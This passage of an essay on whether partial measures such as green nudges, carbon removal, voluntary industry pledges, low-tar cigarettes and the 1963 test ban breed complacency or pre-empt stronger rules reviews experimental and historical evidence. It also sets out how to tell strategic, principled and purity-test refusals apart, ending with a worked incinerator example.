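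The researchers began with 201 online participants, who imagined themselves as policymakers. When they could only introduce the carbon tax or do nothing, 70% chose the tax. When they could choose the tax, the green nudge, both or neither, support for the tax fell to 55%. In a larger repeat, support fell less, from 72% to 63%, and the drop was not quite statistically significant. In a later experiment that stressed the tax's costs to households, the green nudge cut support from 45% to 26%. A nudge about retirement savings had no such effect on support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. The researchers also surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on policy. Of these, 76% supported the tax when they considered it first, compared with 59% when they considered the nudge first.

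The researchers then found two ways to remove the effect. With no extra information, 70% of participants supported the tax when they considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Support for the tax rose to 72% when the researchers explained how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, and to 73% when they instead explained that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge changed little with either explanation, even when people learned how small its effect would be.

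This is encouraging for conditional acceptance, at least where the public hears the condition. It also helps explain why the climate experiments disagree. Solar geoengineering alarms many people, while automatic enrolment in green electricity seems to solve a problem at no cost. Participants in most of the experiments rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, and a measure makes good cover when people think this highly of it. (Experiments on corporate self-regulation have found similar drops in support for laws.) Still, the choices were hypothetical, and nobody knows how much such a drop in support would affect a real vote on a carbon tax.

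### Seat belts, pills and masks

Public health researchers have had the same worry for longer. They call it *risk compensation*, meaning that people who feel protected may take more risks. In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. Later research has mostly found that seat-belt laws save lives, with little sign that belted drivers become more dangerous to others.

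The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which spreads through sex and causes most cervical cancer, raised fears that vaccinated girls would take more sexual risks. A 2016 systematic review of 20 studies found no evidence that they did. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some officials worried that masks would make people careless about other precautions. In 2020, reviewers examined six trials that had measured hand washing in more than 2,000 households, and masks did not reduce it in any of them.

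HIV prevention pills are a partial exception. A 2018 review covered 17 studies of men who have sex with men, and most of the studies found an increase in sex without condoms among users of the pills. The odds of rectal chlamydia were about 60% higher. But the pills are very effective against HIV when people take them as directed, so the extra risk did not cancel their main benefit.

These reviews address only part of the argument for refusal. They show whether people undo a measure's direct benefit, and so how large *r* is. A campaigner who thinks carbon capture will kill a climate bill is making a claim about *q*, the chance of getting the full remedy after accepting the partial one. For example, a driver can wear a seat belt, drive as carefully as before and still lose interest in a campaign for better public transport.

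### What governments and companies do

The experiments have a similar limit. They show that hearing about a partial measure rarely makes people much less willing to act, and that an easy option can draw support away from a costly one when people have to choose, but they can't show what a finance ministry or an oil company will do. In the game with the policymaker, citizens who did less risked their own money, whereas an oil company that persuades a government to wait for carbon removal can profit from the delay. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine in *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". An essay on his website, *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, predicts that these interests will surely use geoengineering as another reason to do too little.

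Politicians have already made this argument openly. According to *Geoengineering*, Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, argued in a 2008 article that geoengineering was a reason to ease off on cutting emissions. Congress was debating climate legislation at the time, and the legislation failed. The article shows that people who oppose cuts find the idea useful, but it is poor evidence that the idea changed any votes.

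*Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, collects case studies from Europe. Petrochemical companies describe a future in which they make plastic from carbon captured from the air, and this relieves them of having to plan to use less oil. In Denmark, the government's climate plans give a surprisingly large role to biochar, a charcoal made from plant matter that stores carbon in soil. This lets intensive livestock farming continue much as before, although nobody knows whether biochar will work on the scale required. In the European Union, agribusiness and the biomass industry have lobbied on carbon removal policy, and the rules let countries count carbon absorbed by land and forests against some of their transport emissions. Markusson and colleagues do not think that everyone involved intends to delay emissions cuts. The delay may simply be the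 combined result of each group promoting a technology that suits it.

These cases are good evidence that companies and governments plan around carbon removal, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have cut emissions more. Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* makes a version of this objection, noting that the usual argument assumes governments are already pursuing the best possible level of cuts. Their record suggests they are not. If a government was never going to close its coal plants, having geoengineering as a new excuse makes no difference, although it might if the government was wavering.

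Expert opinion can't settle the matter either. In 2018 and 2019, McLaren and colleagues held nine workshops with 66 academics, industry representatives, campaigners, students and others. They presented futures in which carbon removal fell short of expectations and emissions cuts came late, and asked how plausible these were and what might prevent them. Many participants shared the concern that removal could discourage emissions cuts, but some who accepted that governments had delayed cuts in the past struggled to believe that removal was causing delay now. Since the researchers had written this effect into the scenarios, the workshops are more useful for ideas about preventing it than as proof that it happens.

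Supporters of removal often answer the worry by saying that "we need to do both". *Beyond ‘doing both’* calls this phrase empty unless the speaker explains how much each should contribute. Carbonfuture, a company that runs a marketplace for carbon removal, compared the climate to an overflowing bath: people must turn off the tap and unplug the drain. A reader could easily conclude that the two matter equally, when cuts have to contribute most. The article recommends saying how small a part removal can play, which emissions it should offset, and which industries have obstructed cuts. The nudge experiments suggest that being open in this way can help with individuals, but the article accepts that careful wording won't solve the problem without regulation and public pressure.

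Separate targets for cuts and removal would constrain governments more. If a country promises only to reach net zero, meaning that removals balance whatever it still emits, it can replace a tonne of cuts today with a tonne of removal that it expects in 2045. If the removal fails, the country will have done neither. With separate targets, it would still have to make the cuts whether or not the technology worked. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, argue that policies of this kind could prevent removal from delaying cuts while still helping it to grow. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023), who support removal, accept in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* that removal, or plans for it, may delay cuts in some cases. An environmental group that fears complacency could therefore support public money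 for removal on condition that the law sets a separate, binding target for cuts.

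## When voluntary or limited measures keep stronger rules away

Industries sometimes admit that they restrain themselves to avoid regulation. Herbert Phillips, technical director of the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, thought the only way to escape it was to "move faster than the government". In 1995, six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they hoped to head off legal restrictions. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) cites both examples. These examples show that companies try to pre-empt regulation, but not how often they succeed or whether the public loses when they do.

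### Do voluntary programmes reduce demand for laws?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental laws. They recruited some activists through the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, which emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to its political alerts. In late 2013, 2,374 people completed that survey. They recruited others from the signers of an online petition about climate change that they had co-sponsored, writing to 10,710 of them, about 16% of whom responded.

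Participants first read arguments for and against a strict law and said whether they wanted it. They then imagined that every company in the industry had voluntarily taken a smaller step, and answered again. Finally, they imagined that only half the companies had taken it. The step was either "deep" or "shallow", and the *Supporting Information* (2018) for the study gives the wording for all six issues:

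| Issue | Strict law | Deep voluntary step | Shallow voluntary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 40% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 20% |
| Cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 50 | At least 40 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2014 | Labels from 2020 |
| Neonics (insecticides that can harm bees) | Ban | Safety training for farmers, and no sales for crops that attract bees | Training only |
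| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 70% recycled content | 30% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds are at risk | 60% fewer bird deaths | 25% fewer |

Some of the shallow steps offered very little. Federal rules already required neonic labels to explain how to avoid harming bees, and the researchers considered 40 miles per gallon similar to the existing standard for cars.

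Modest programmes still reduced support for strict laws in all three groups, most strongly when every company joined. Malhotra (2019) illustrated the size of the effect with simulated contests. The side that wanted regulation won 68% of them when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry took a shallow step, and 4% when it took a deep one. These percentages don't measure how many people changed their minds. Malhotra concluded that the number of companies taking part mattered more than what they did, and that industry-wide greenwashing may therefore work.

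The fall to 4% does not necessarily show complacency. Someone who wants to ban tuna sales because the fish are disappearing might reasonably decide that closing 40% of their waters is enough. The fall to 16% is more worrying, because people gave up on strict laws in return for steps that would have changed much less.

Other researchers have found the opposite effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies on whether people wanted the law to require practices that companies had already adopted, such as selling cage-free eggs or using sustainable forestry. Announcing the corporate change could increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) appear to describe the same research in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* They call the increase moderate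 and say it occurred particularly among conservatives.

Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary step, such as a ban on plastic containers when companies had offered to use recycled plastic, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make other companies do what one had already done. A company that has switched to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, and it may even want a law that makes its competitors switch too. But if every company has already acted, people may think a law is unnecessary.

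Kim and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for laws requiring a refundable deposit on bottles. The pledges made the company seem more moral and credible but did not make it more persuasive for or against such a law. The second experiment used neonics, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest fall in support. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about three points on a 100-point scale. They thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support, but they also thought someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less.

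Kim and colleagues also repeated the scenario in which a whole industry acts. Support for regulation did not fall significantly in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, it fell by less than two points, which was marginally significant. So the number of companies taking part can't fully explain why the earlier studies disagreed, and the original effect may have been unusually large.

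*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) also provides evidence against a large effect. In an experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, offering people a climate-friendly investment did not reduce their political donations or their intention to vote for climate regulation. A repeat of the experiment in the United Kingdom gave similar results, and the estimates suggested a modest increase in support.

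Campaigners therefore have reason to doubt the claim that voluntary measures generally turn the public against laws. But Kim and colleagues tested only the public, and they note that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help companies when they lobby regulators directly. Malhotra and colleagues' findings on activists and officials matter more here, because a bill can fail when a few legislators or campaign groups lose interest, even if most voters still want it.

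### When the public gains from pre-emption

A law also needs people willing to organise and lobby for it, which takes time and money. Maxwell and colleagues published the final version of their model of this problem in 2000. In the model, the firms in an industry first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees how much they have cut and decides whether to campaign for a law, knowing that the firms will lobby against it. The firms then make and sell their products under whatever limits result.

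The firms' best strategy is often to cut just enough pollution that a campaign is no longer worthwhile for the public. Suppose that if the firms do nothing, the public can win a law worth 100 by spending 40 on a campaign, for a net gain of 60. The firms instead make a voluntary cut worth 70. The public could still campaign for a law, but it would have less to gain and would lobby less. Suppose it would spend 35 and end up with protection worth 105 in total. Its net gain would still be 70, so it has no reason to campaign. No law passes, but the public gains 70 instead of 60. The firms also gain if the cut costs them less than the law and the lobbying would have.

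Maxwell and colleagues prove that both sides gain whenever firms choose to pre-empt a law, provided that one side's lobbying has little effect on how much the other side achieves with an extra dollar. A voluntary cut then increases the total protection that a later campaign would win, as it did from 100 to 105 in the example. But the public could lose if the cut weakened its threat to campaign. Suppose the cut made the firms look so responsible that a campaign costing 30 would now bring total protection of only 80. The firms could then prevent a campaign with a cut worth 50, leaving the public worse off than if the firms had done nothing. Advocates who call a voluntary programme a cover for the status quo need evidence that it weakens later campaigns in this way.

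Even when the public gains, there may be more pollution than the law would have allowed. In the first example, people accept protection worth 70 instead of 100 because they save the cost of a campaign. This makes sense if the people who save the money are also the ones breathing the smoke. It is worse for hens or future generations, who get weaker protection while the campaigners acting for them save the money.

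The model also assumes that the firms can't reverse their cuts, for example because they have built the cuts into their machinery, and that the public can see what the cuts achieve. A promise that a company can quietly drop once a bill has failed offers the public much less.

If campaigning for a law is too expensive, the firms face no threat of regulation and don't cut pollution. As campaigning becomes cheaper, they have to make larger cuts to prevent a law, until at some point they may prefer to fight it. To test whether the threat of regulation drives voluntary cuts, Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 toxic chemicals whose release the law did not restrict. American releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of manufactured goods, even after the researchers allowed for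 the fact that pollution levels might affect membership. This fits the theory, but companies also had to publish their releases from 1987, and some may have cut them to avoid bad publicity.

Governments can also get a worse result by being too willing to negotiate. *When Firms Self-Regulate* finds that self-regulation improves welfare when a regulator can only impose mandatory rules, but reduces it when the regulator chooses a voluntary agreement instead.

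Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add timing. When a firm restrains itself, the government saves the administrative cost of regulating it. The regulator therefore has a reason to wait for the firm to act, while the firm has a reason to hold out as long as it can. Suppose the harm costs society 5 a year and a rule would cost 10 to administer. If the firm acts after one year, waiting has saved 10 and cost 5, but if it takes three years, waiting has cost 15, which is more than the rule would have cost to administer.

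Egorov and Harstad find that when no regulator is ready to act, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and activists benefit from being able to pressure them directly. When a regulator is ready to act, firms restrain themselves to avoid a law, and this private bargaining benefits the firms and harms the activists. So a company's promise is worth more to campaigners when the government would not have acted.

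### Low-tar cigarettes

Tobacco companies began to promote filtered cigarettes in the 1950s, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, and low-tar brands followed. Tar, the sticky residue in tobacco smoke, contains many of the chemicals that cause cancer. In 1966 the US Public Health Service stated that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful. From 1968 the National Cancer Institute worked for about a decade with outside scientists, some from the industry, to develop a less hazardous cigarette. In 1981 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, advised smokers who couldn't quit to switch to low-tar brands, as long as they didn't smoke more or change how they smoked.

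This advice was reasonable at the time, because heavier smokers had more lung cancer and tar painted on the skin of mice caused tumours. But the tar figures came from a machine that took a two-second puff once a minute. Manufacturers lowered its readings partly by making tiny holes in the filter, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke. Smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine took bigger or more frequent puffs, or smoked more cigarettes. Many blocked the holes with their lips or fingers without realising it. Between the mid-1950s and the late 1990s, the tar reading of the average American cigarette fell from about 37 milligrams to about 12, but smokers' actual intake fell much less.

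Monograph 13, a 2001 evidence review by the National Cancer Institute, found no sign that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had improved public health. Smokers who switched brands by choice seemed to make up for all the lost nicotine, and lung cancer among older smokers had kept rising as low-tar brands spread. Many people had switched because they were worried about their health, and the report concluded that the marketing may have discouraged some from quitting. In a 2004 study of more than 900,000 American adults, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues found that men and women who smoked low-tar brands were as likely to die of lung cancer as those who smoked medium-tar ones. The risk was higher for people who smoked unfiltered high-tar cigarettes, so the earliest design changes may have done some good.

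Low-tar cigarettes did serious harm to smokers who chose them instead of quitting. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had known for decades that smokers compensated and had still marketed these brands as less harmful. Congress banned words such as "light" and "low" from cigarette packaging in a 2009 law. But there is less evidence that low-tar cigarettes kept other laws from passing. Congress had already required health warnings and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to 23% in 2001. It might have fallen faster without low-tar brands, but they didn't end the campaign against smoking.

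They did leave many health campaigners suspicious of any product that tobacco companies call safer. E-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid without burning tobacco, arrived in American and European shops a few years after Monograph 13. The suspicion grew in 2018 when Altria, which owns the US maker of Marlboro, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of the e-cigarette maker JUUL. Campaigners also worried about teenagers, since 27.5% of American high-school students in a 2019 survey had used e-cigarettes in the previous month.

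The comparison with low-tar cigarettes is weak on the most important point, which is how e-cigarettes affect the people who use them. In 2017 Lion Shahab and colleagues found that people who had switched completely had much lower levels of several cancer-causing chemicals in their bodies than smokers did, though people who both smoked and vaped did not. Peter Hajek and colleagues then ran a trial with 886 people who wanted to quit smoking. After a year, 18% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped, compared with 9.9% of those given products such as nicotine patches. Most who quit with e-cigarettes were still vaping. A campaigner who tells smokers that e-cigarettes are just another low-tar trick may therefore keep some of them smoking. The danger to teenagers who have never smoked is a better reason to restrict sales.

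In 2018 JUUL stopped selling sweet and fruity flavours in shops, which Malhotra interpreted as an attempt to prevent stricter rules, such as a ban on all sales in shops. If so, it gained the company little time, because in January 2020 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would act against cartridges in every flavour except tobacco and menthol.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

By the late 1950s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. One component, strontium-90, behaves like calcium in the body, and scientists in St. Louis found it in children's baby teeth. Parents' fear of contaminated milk helped build a large American protest movement that included the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and Women Strike for Peace. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests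 in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them to continue underground.

In his 1984 essay *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer described how the protest movement shrank and public concern about nuclear war fell after the treaty. In 1959, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem, but only 16% did so in 1964, and the subject soon disappeared from such polls. The United States carried out more than 700 further tests, roughly twice as many as before the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously and the weapons laboratories stayed strong. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986.

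Boyer thought the treaty contributed to the decline by making the danger seem smaller and moving the explosions out of sight. But he also blamed the promise of peaceful nuclear power, the reassuring complexity of deterrence theory, and the Vietnam War, which drew away many people who might have protested against the bomb. The war makes it especially hard to know how much the treaty mattered, since American involvement grew sharply within two years of the signing.

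The treaty's direct benefit was large. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts and fell to about 0.005 by the end of the century. France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, but on a much smaller scale. The treaty almost fully resolved parents' worries about strontium in milk, but did far less about the danger of nuclear war. The movement lost many members because it had recruited them through their worry about fallout. Many had got what they wanted, so their leaving didn't necessarily mean they had become complacent.

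Whether campaigners should have held out for a ban on all tests depends on how close one was. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about how many inspections to allow each year to check for secret underground explosions. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. President Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. Such a ban was possible, but campaigners who refused the partial treaty would have been accepting more fallout for an uncertain chance of getting it.

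Other treaties did follow the partial test ban. Governments agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and the Americans and Soviets limited some of their own missiles in 1972. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A complete test ban did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force. The protest movement also came back, and in June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race. The partial treaty may have set back the campaign for a complete ban by many years, but it didn't end that campaign or stop governments from making further agreements.

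### Conditions that favour the charge

The charge that partial measures serve as cover fits low-tar cigarettes well, because smokers couldn't compare the tar reading with what reached their lungs, and the companies didn't want to tell them. An early, widely publicised independent test of smokers' actual exposure would have removed much of the reassurance. AI companies' promises could also be cover if outsiders can't check whether the companies have kept them.

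A partial measure can also keep stronger rules away without any hidden failure. The test ban worked as promised, but it removed the part of the danger that had brought people into the movement. Campaigners who recruit through the most visible harm are likely to lose supporters when somebody fixes it, and they may need to explain the remaining danger before that happens.

The charge is also more convincing if a whole industry announces a joint programme just as legislators are considering a bill, especially if companies can abandon the programme once the bill has failed. It is much weaker if one company acts alone and no law is expected. In that case, the evidence from Coca-Cola and Walmart suggests that public support for regulation will barely change, and campaigners can use the company's example to argue that its competitors should have to do the same.

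## Telling a purity test from a refusal on strategy or principle

Evidence about complacency and pre-emption can change the mind of someone who refuses a measure because of its likely effects. It matters much less to someone who thinks taking part is wrong, or who would lose the trust of other campaigners by accepting it.

A strategic refusal rests on a forecast of the measure's effects. A principled refusal rests on the belief that accepting the measure would make the refuser party to a wrong, even if it reduced the harm. In a purity test, members judge one another's loyalty by whether they reject the measure. One campaigner might oppose a law requiring larger cages because she expects it to delay a ban by ten years. Another might oppose it because he thinks caging animals is wrong and won't help design the cages. A third might oppose it because members who backed the last cage reform lost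 their friends in the movement.

### Complicity and clean hands

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams published "A Critique of Utilitarianism", an attack on the view that the right act is whichever one has the best consequences. He imagined George, a chemist with a young family who can't find work. A colleague tells him of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences count, George should take it. (Some people who work on safety at AI companies face a similar choice.)

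Williams thought this reasoning left out George's special responsibility for what he does himself, rather than what others do. George has also built his life partly around opposing these weapons. If he must drop that commitment whenever other people's plans make doing so efficient, his actions no longer express his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, but he didn't think integrity always takes priority. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot 20 villagers but will free 19 of them if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but that this was far from obvious.

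Advocates may also refuse for a related reason, to avoid complicity. Someone who knowingly helps with a wrong shares some responsibility for it, even if the wrongdoer could have managed without them. A scientist who designs larger cages for an egg producer contributes more to the wrong than a campaigner who only says that larger cages are better. But the campaigner may still worry that she concedes that caging hens is acceptable if she negotiates over cage size.

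The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison made this kind of argument about slavery. In January 1831, in the first issue of his newspaper *The Liberator*, he apologised for having endorsed gradual abolition. He demanded that slaveholders free everyone immediately and without compensation, because he believed slavery was a sin that nobody had a right to continue, even for a few more years. He later refused to vote under a constitution that protected slavery, and in 1854 he burned a copy of it in public.

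Garrison demanded immediate abolition but did not expect it. He wrote in August 1831 that abolition would be gradual in the end, however earnestly people pressed for it to be immediate. He had never said that slavery would be ended by a single blow, but "that it ought to be, we shall always contend". He accepted some partial measures. In 1846 British supporters paid about $700 for the legal freedom of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and risked recapture if he went home. Some abolitionists objected that the payment recognised a right to own him, but Garrison defended it. He also welcomed the Emancipation Proclamation of 1863, although it left slavery in place in the border states that had stayed in the Union.

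The usual objection to principled refusal is that victims suffer so that the refuser can avoid complicity. If George turns down the job, the weapons may arrive sooner, and the people they kill will gain nothing from his integrity. Slave-catchers might have seized Douglass, but not the abolitionists who objected to buying his freedom.

Williams addressed part of this reply in a later essay on "moral self-indulgence". He accepted that someone who refuses mainly out of concern for their own virtue is self-indulgent, but George may be thinking about the weapons, not himself. This is a fair defence of George's character, but it doesn't make his refusal any less harmful to other people.

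Principle also gives a better reason for refusing to work on a measure than for blocking it. A campaigner who won't help design cages can leave the work to others. But if she lobbies against a law requiring larger cages, the hens may lose the extra space, and her wish not to take part doesn't justify that loss. She needs a reason to expect the law to do more harm than good, or an argument that the law itself wrongs the hens.

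### Why weighing a compromise can look like betrayal

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a *tragic trade-off* is between two sacred values, such as one life and another.

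In one of their experiments, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two dying boys. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy, and others read that he thought about it for a long time.

When Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money, participants' outrage averaged 1.51 on a seven-point scale. When he made the same choice after long thought, it averaged 3.43. When he had to choose between two boys, participants were less outraged if he deliberated (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37).

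A campaigner who calculates the break-even share for a partial measure may therefore lose her colleagues' respect for doing so, even if she ends up refusing the measure. Their reaction probably depends largely on what they think she is weighing. The trade-off is taboo if they think she is weighing hens' suffering against an egg producer's profits, but tragic if they think she is weighing the suffering of today's hens against that of hens ten years from now. In the tragic case, taking her time should earn their respect.

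Thinking about taboo trade-offs may also prompt people to reaffirm their loyalties. Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked how willing they were to campaign against a proposal to let people buy and sell adoption rights. Mainstream liberals averaged 4.35 out of 7 if they answered this question first, but 5.68 if they had just considered a list of trades in things such as votes and organs. Conservatives rose from 4.48 to 5.46, while libertarians and Marxists hardly changed. The list may have made the liberals and conservatives feel tainted, or it may have convinced them that the threat was real.

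People also think this way about subjects less grave than a dying child. In *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) asked 1,610 people about five political issues and how far their views reflected their core moral beliefs. Those who saw an issue in moral terms were less willing to accept a compromise on it, even when he allowed for how extreme their views were. A second study, of 1,345 people, found the same pattern with Social Security, the American public pension, which people don't usually consider a moral issue. Participants with strong moral convictions were less keen on a candidate who shared their view but would negotiate. How important people thought the issue was and how directly it affected them mattered much less, as Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* points out.

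Ryan also offered participants money on condition that a group on the other side of the pension debate received some too. The largest offer was $4 for the participant and $5 for the group. About 65% of those whose opponents were conservative took nothing, as did 44% of those whose opponents were progressive. People with stronger moral convictions were somewhat more likely to refuse. Ryan interprets these refusals as following a rule at the expense of gain. But giving up $4 to keep $5 from a political opponent could also be reasonable strategy, so a refusal doesn't show whether someone was following a rule or acting strategically.

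Moral conviction can also make bargaining harder. In three experiments, Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020), in *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, had participants play legislators and bargain for real money with someone who disagreed with them about a policy. Each earned more if the other conceded more, but both got nothing if they failed to make a deal. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers reported that most pairs reached a deal on funding for stem cell research, but fewer than on road tolls (60% compared with 72%). The two issues differ in other ways, but participants with stronger moral convictions also bargained more aggressively.

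A campaign's own messages may add to the difficulty. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with arguments against crime surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments persuaded people but also made them see the issue in more moral terms, which may leave them less willing to compromise. Arguments that avoided morality were also persuasive, and they made people see the issue in less moral terms.

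### Doing some good for selfish reasons

Many partial measures come from companies that expect to benefit from them, and people can judge a good deed done for gain more harshly than plain self-interest. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) told 145 adults about the owner of a department store chain who wanted more customers. Some read that he had spent millions on advertising, and others that he had given millions to charity for the publicity. On a nine-point scale of how moral and likeable he was, the advertiser averaged 6.34 and the donor 5.70.

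Newman and Cain think that a donation made for publicity leads people to imagine the same gift without the selfish motive, whereas an advertisement doesn't make them think of charity. When they reminded participants that the donor could have bought advertising instead, his rating rose to 6.53. When they reminded others that the advertiser could have given the money to charity, his rating fell to 5.49. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 501 Americans in *The tainted altruism effect* (2022). The gap was larger, with the advertiser rated 6.76 and the donor 5.28, and the reminders again reversed it.

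Häggström judged Anthropic's 14-day wait against abandoning the project. A company that makes a small concession may attract more anger than a competitor that makes none, because people see the concession and ask why the company didn't do more.

Disgust at mixed motives can also leave less money for the people a campaign wants to help. In another experiment by Newman and Cain, participants imagined choosing someone to run a fund-raising drive. One candidate took a share of the proceeds but could raise more overall. To avoid hiring him, participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of about $173,000 in funds for their cause, while those who imagined running a company gave up about $59,000.

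### Loyalty and competition between groups

Campaign groups with similar aims compete for the same volunteers and donors, and a group can stand out by being stricter than the others. But disagreement inside a movement is often sincere. The sociologist Robert Benford studied nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, during the 1980s. In 1993 he described their *frame disputes*, or arguments within a movement over how to interpret an issue. The groups disagreed about what had caused the arms race, what people should do about it, and how to present the case to the public.

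Advocates can disagree about a partial measure because they disagree about the cause of the problem. In the early 1980s, many American groups wanted a freeze, which would have stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building more nuclear weapons but left their existing ones in place. A group that blames the arms race on militarism may well find a freeze superficial, while a group that worries mainly about new missiles may think it an excellent start. This disagreement becomes a purity test only when a group uses its members' opinions of the freeze to decide who still belongs.

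A test like this can help the group that uses it, whether or not it helps the hens. In 1994 the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict churches thrive because their demands drive away people who would enjoy the benefits of membership without contributing much. A campaign that expels anyone who takes a company's money may likewise end up with fewer but more dedicated members, and it will be harder for the company to influence.

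### Signs that outsiders can check

Outsiders can't see a refuser's motives, but they can look at what the refuser says and does.

| What to check | Strategic refusal | Principled refusal | Purity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the refuser name a version they would accept? | Yes, one that avoids the effect they fear | Sometimes, if it would not make them party to the wrong | No, or the terms change once somebody meets them |
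| Does the view move when evidence on effects moves? | Yes | No, and the refuser says so | No, though the refuser may still argue about effects |
| Do members suffer for accepting? | Sometimes, if refusal works only when everyone joins in | Rarely, since each person answers for their own conduct | Yes, even when their acceptance changes nothing |
| Does the same standard apply to allies' measures? | Yes | Yes | Often not |

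Each sign can mislead. Someone who refuses a measure in the hope of a better offer has good reason to hide the least they would accept. A trade union may punish strike-breakers for strategic reasons, because a strike fails if too many people work. Campaigners may reasonably trust an ally's promise more than an opponent's if the ally has kept its promises before. Several signs together are therefore more convincing than any one alone.

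Suppose a campaign group wants its town to close a waste incinerator when the licence ends in 2030. The operator offers to install a £4 million filter that would remove 60% of the soot. The group's committee opposes the filter because the operator would want extra years of business to recover the cost, and the council might extend the licence. The committee says it would accept the filter if the closing date stood. The operator then signs an agreement to close in 2030.

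Ruth, the treasurer, now supports the filter. Her objection was strategic, and the agreement has met it. Owen still won't endorse the plan because he thinks it is wrong to burn waste beside a school, however clean the chimney. His refusal looks principled because he took the same view last year of a hospital incinerator run by friends of the campaign, and he doesn't lobby against the filter or criticise Ruth.

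The chair, who had agreed to the committee's original condition, now says that the filter must remove 90% of the soot. She has also taken a member off the mailing list for praising the agreement in the local newspaper. Yet last year she congratulated the hospital on a filter that removed only 30%. This looks like a purity test, though she may just expect the operator to break its word. If that is her worry, the group could ask the council to rule out an extension. If she rejects that too and can't say what would satisfy her, it becomes hard to believe that she is only worried about the operator.

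### Mixed motives and unfair accusations

Most people who refuse a measure probably have more than one reason. Chen and Schonger, two scholars of law and economics, propose detecting a mixture of duty and concern for consequences by testing whether a person's choice changes with the chance that it will have any effect. Suppose another member thinks the filter is worth 10 to the town but feels that voting for the operator's plan is a wrong that weighs 2. If her vote is certain to decide the matter, she votes for the filter. If it has only a one in ten chance of doing so, the expected benefit falls to 1 and she votes against. Someone who cared only about consequences or only about duty would not change their vote between the two cases.

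People can also call a refusal a purity test to avoid answering it. The chair may care a great deal about loyalty and still be right that the filter will keep the incinerator open. Her treatment of the member who praised the agreement doesn't show whether she is right about that. Supporters of the filter still have to show that the council will close the incinerator in 2030, which will be harder if the operator has broken such an agreement before.

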